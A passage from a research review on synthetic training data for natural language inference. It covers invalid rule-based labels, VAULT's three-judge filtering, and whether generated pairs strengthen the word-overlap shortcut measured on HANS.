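Kang and colleagues took labels from their table of label combinations, but some of its entries are logically invalid. For example, the premise "A woman walks her dog" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A woman walks her poodle". Replacing "poodle" with the more general "dog" reproduces the premise, which entails itself, but the table labels the new pair neutral. The word replacements also ignore context. "A man is not driving a car" doesn't entail "A man is not driving a vehicle", since he might be driving a truck. Kang and colleagues left context-sensitive rules to future work. LIT also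 takes its labels from its rules, and the abstract by リドワーン and colleagues mentions no further check.

VAULT applies a stricter test, using three judges. The paper calls this step "human validation" in one place, but its method section describes only language models. 16,147 examples passed with one judge, 9,312 with two, and 6,438 with all three. At least one of the other two judges rejected 60% of the examples that the first had accepted, which suggests that many of the labels were open to dispute. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 91.0% with one judge to 92.1% with three, despite there being fewer examples.

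Three judges help more when they make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, about half of the 140 failures above would pass with a correct label and fewer than 0.1% with a wrong one. If the judges always err together, 5% of the accepted examples would have wrong labels, the same share as before selection. Requiring agreement also removes pairs that are correct but difficult, as Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge.

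VAULT's examples improved the reported scores even without any judges, whereas unchecked labels did serious harm in Yi and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because VAULT generates a hypothesis to fit a given label, while filling random gaps doesn't take the label into account.

### Synthetic data and word overlap

Generated examples could also strengthen a shortcut if the language model that writes them relies on it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to write new pairs for a given label, and a second copy to classify pairs. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 generated pairs, without an adversary or any check of the labels.

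They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. They started from six classifiers that had seen different amounts of MNLI, and this pattern appeared clearly only for the one trained on 20,000 pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, accuracy on HANS was higher after further training on real MNLI pairs than after further training on synthetic ones.

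As a check, they selected synthetic pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailments in the lexical overlap part of HANS then fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore reinforce the shortcut, though the unselected data were much less biased.

The counts of pairs with complete overlap help to explain why.

| Data | Entailments with complete overlap | Other pairs with complete overlap | How often overlap means entailment |
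|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (391,722 pairs) | 2,139 | 241 | 90% |
| Synthetic (1,819,813 pairs) | 24,360 | 2,194 | 92% |

The overlap rule is only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, although exceptions to it make up 0.12% of all pairs there, compared with 0.06% in MNLI. Some of these exceptions may be entailments that the generator wrote when asked for a contradiction or a neutral pair, but Zhang and Pavlick didn't check how many.
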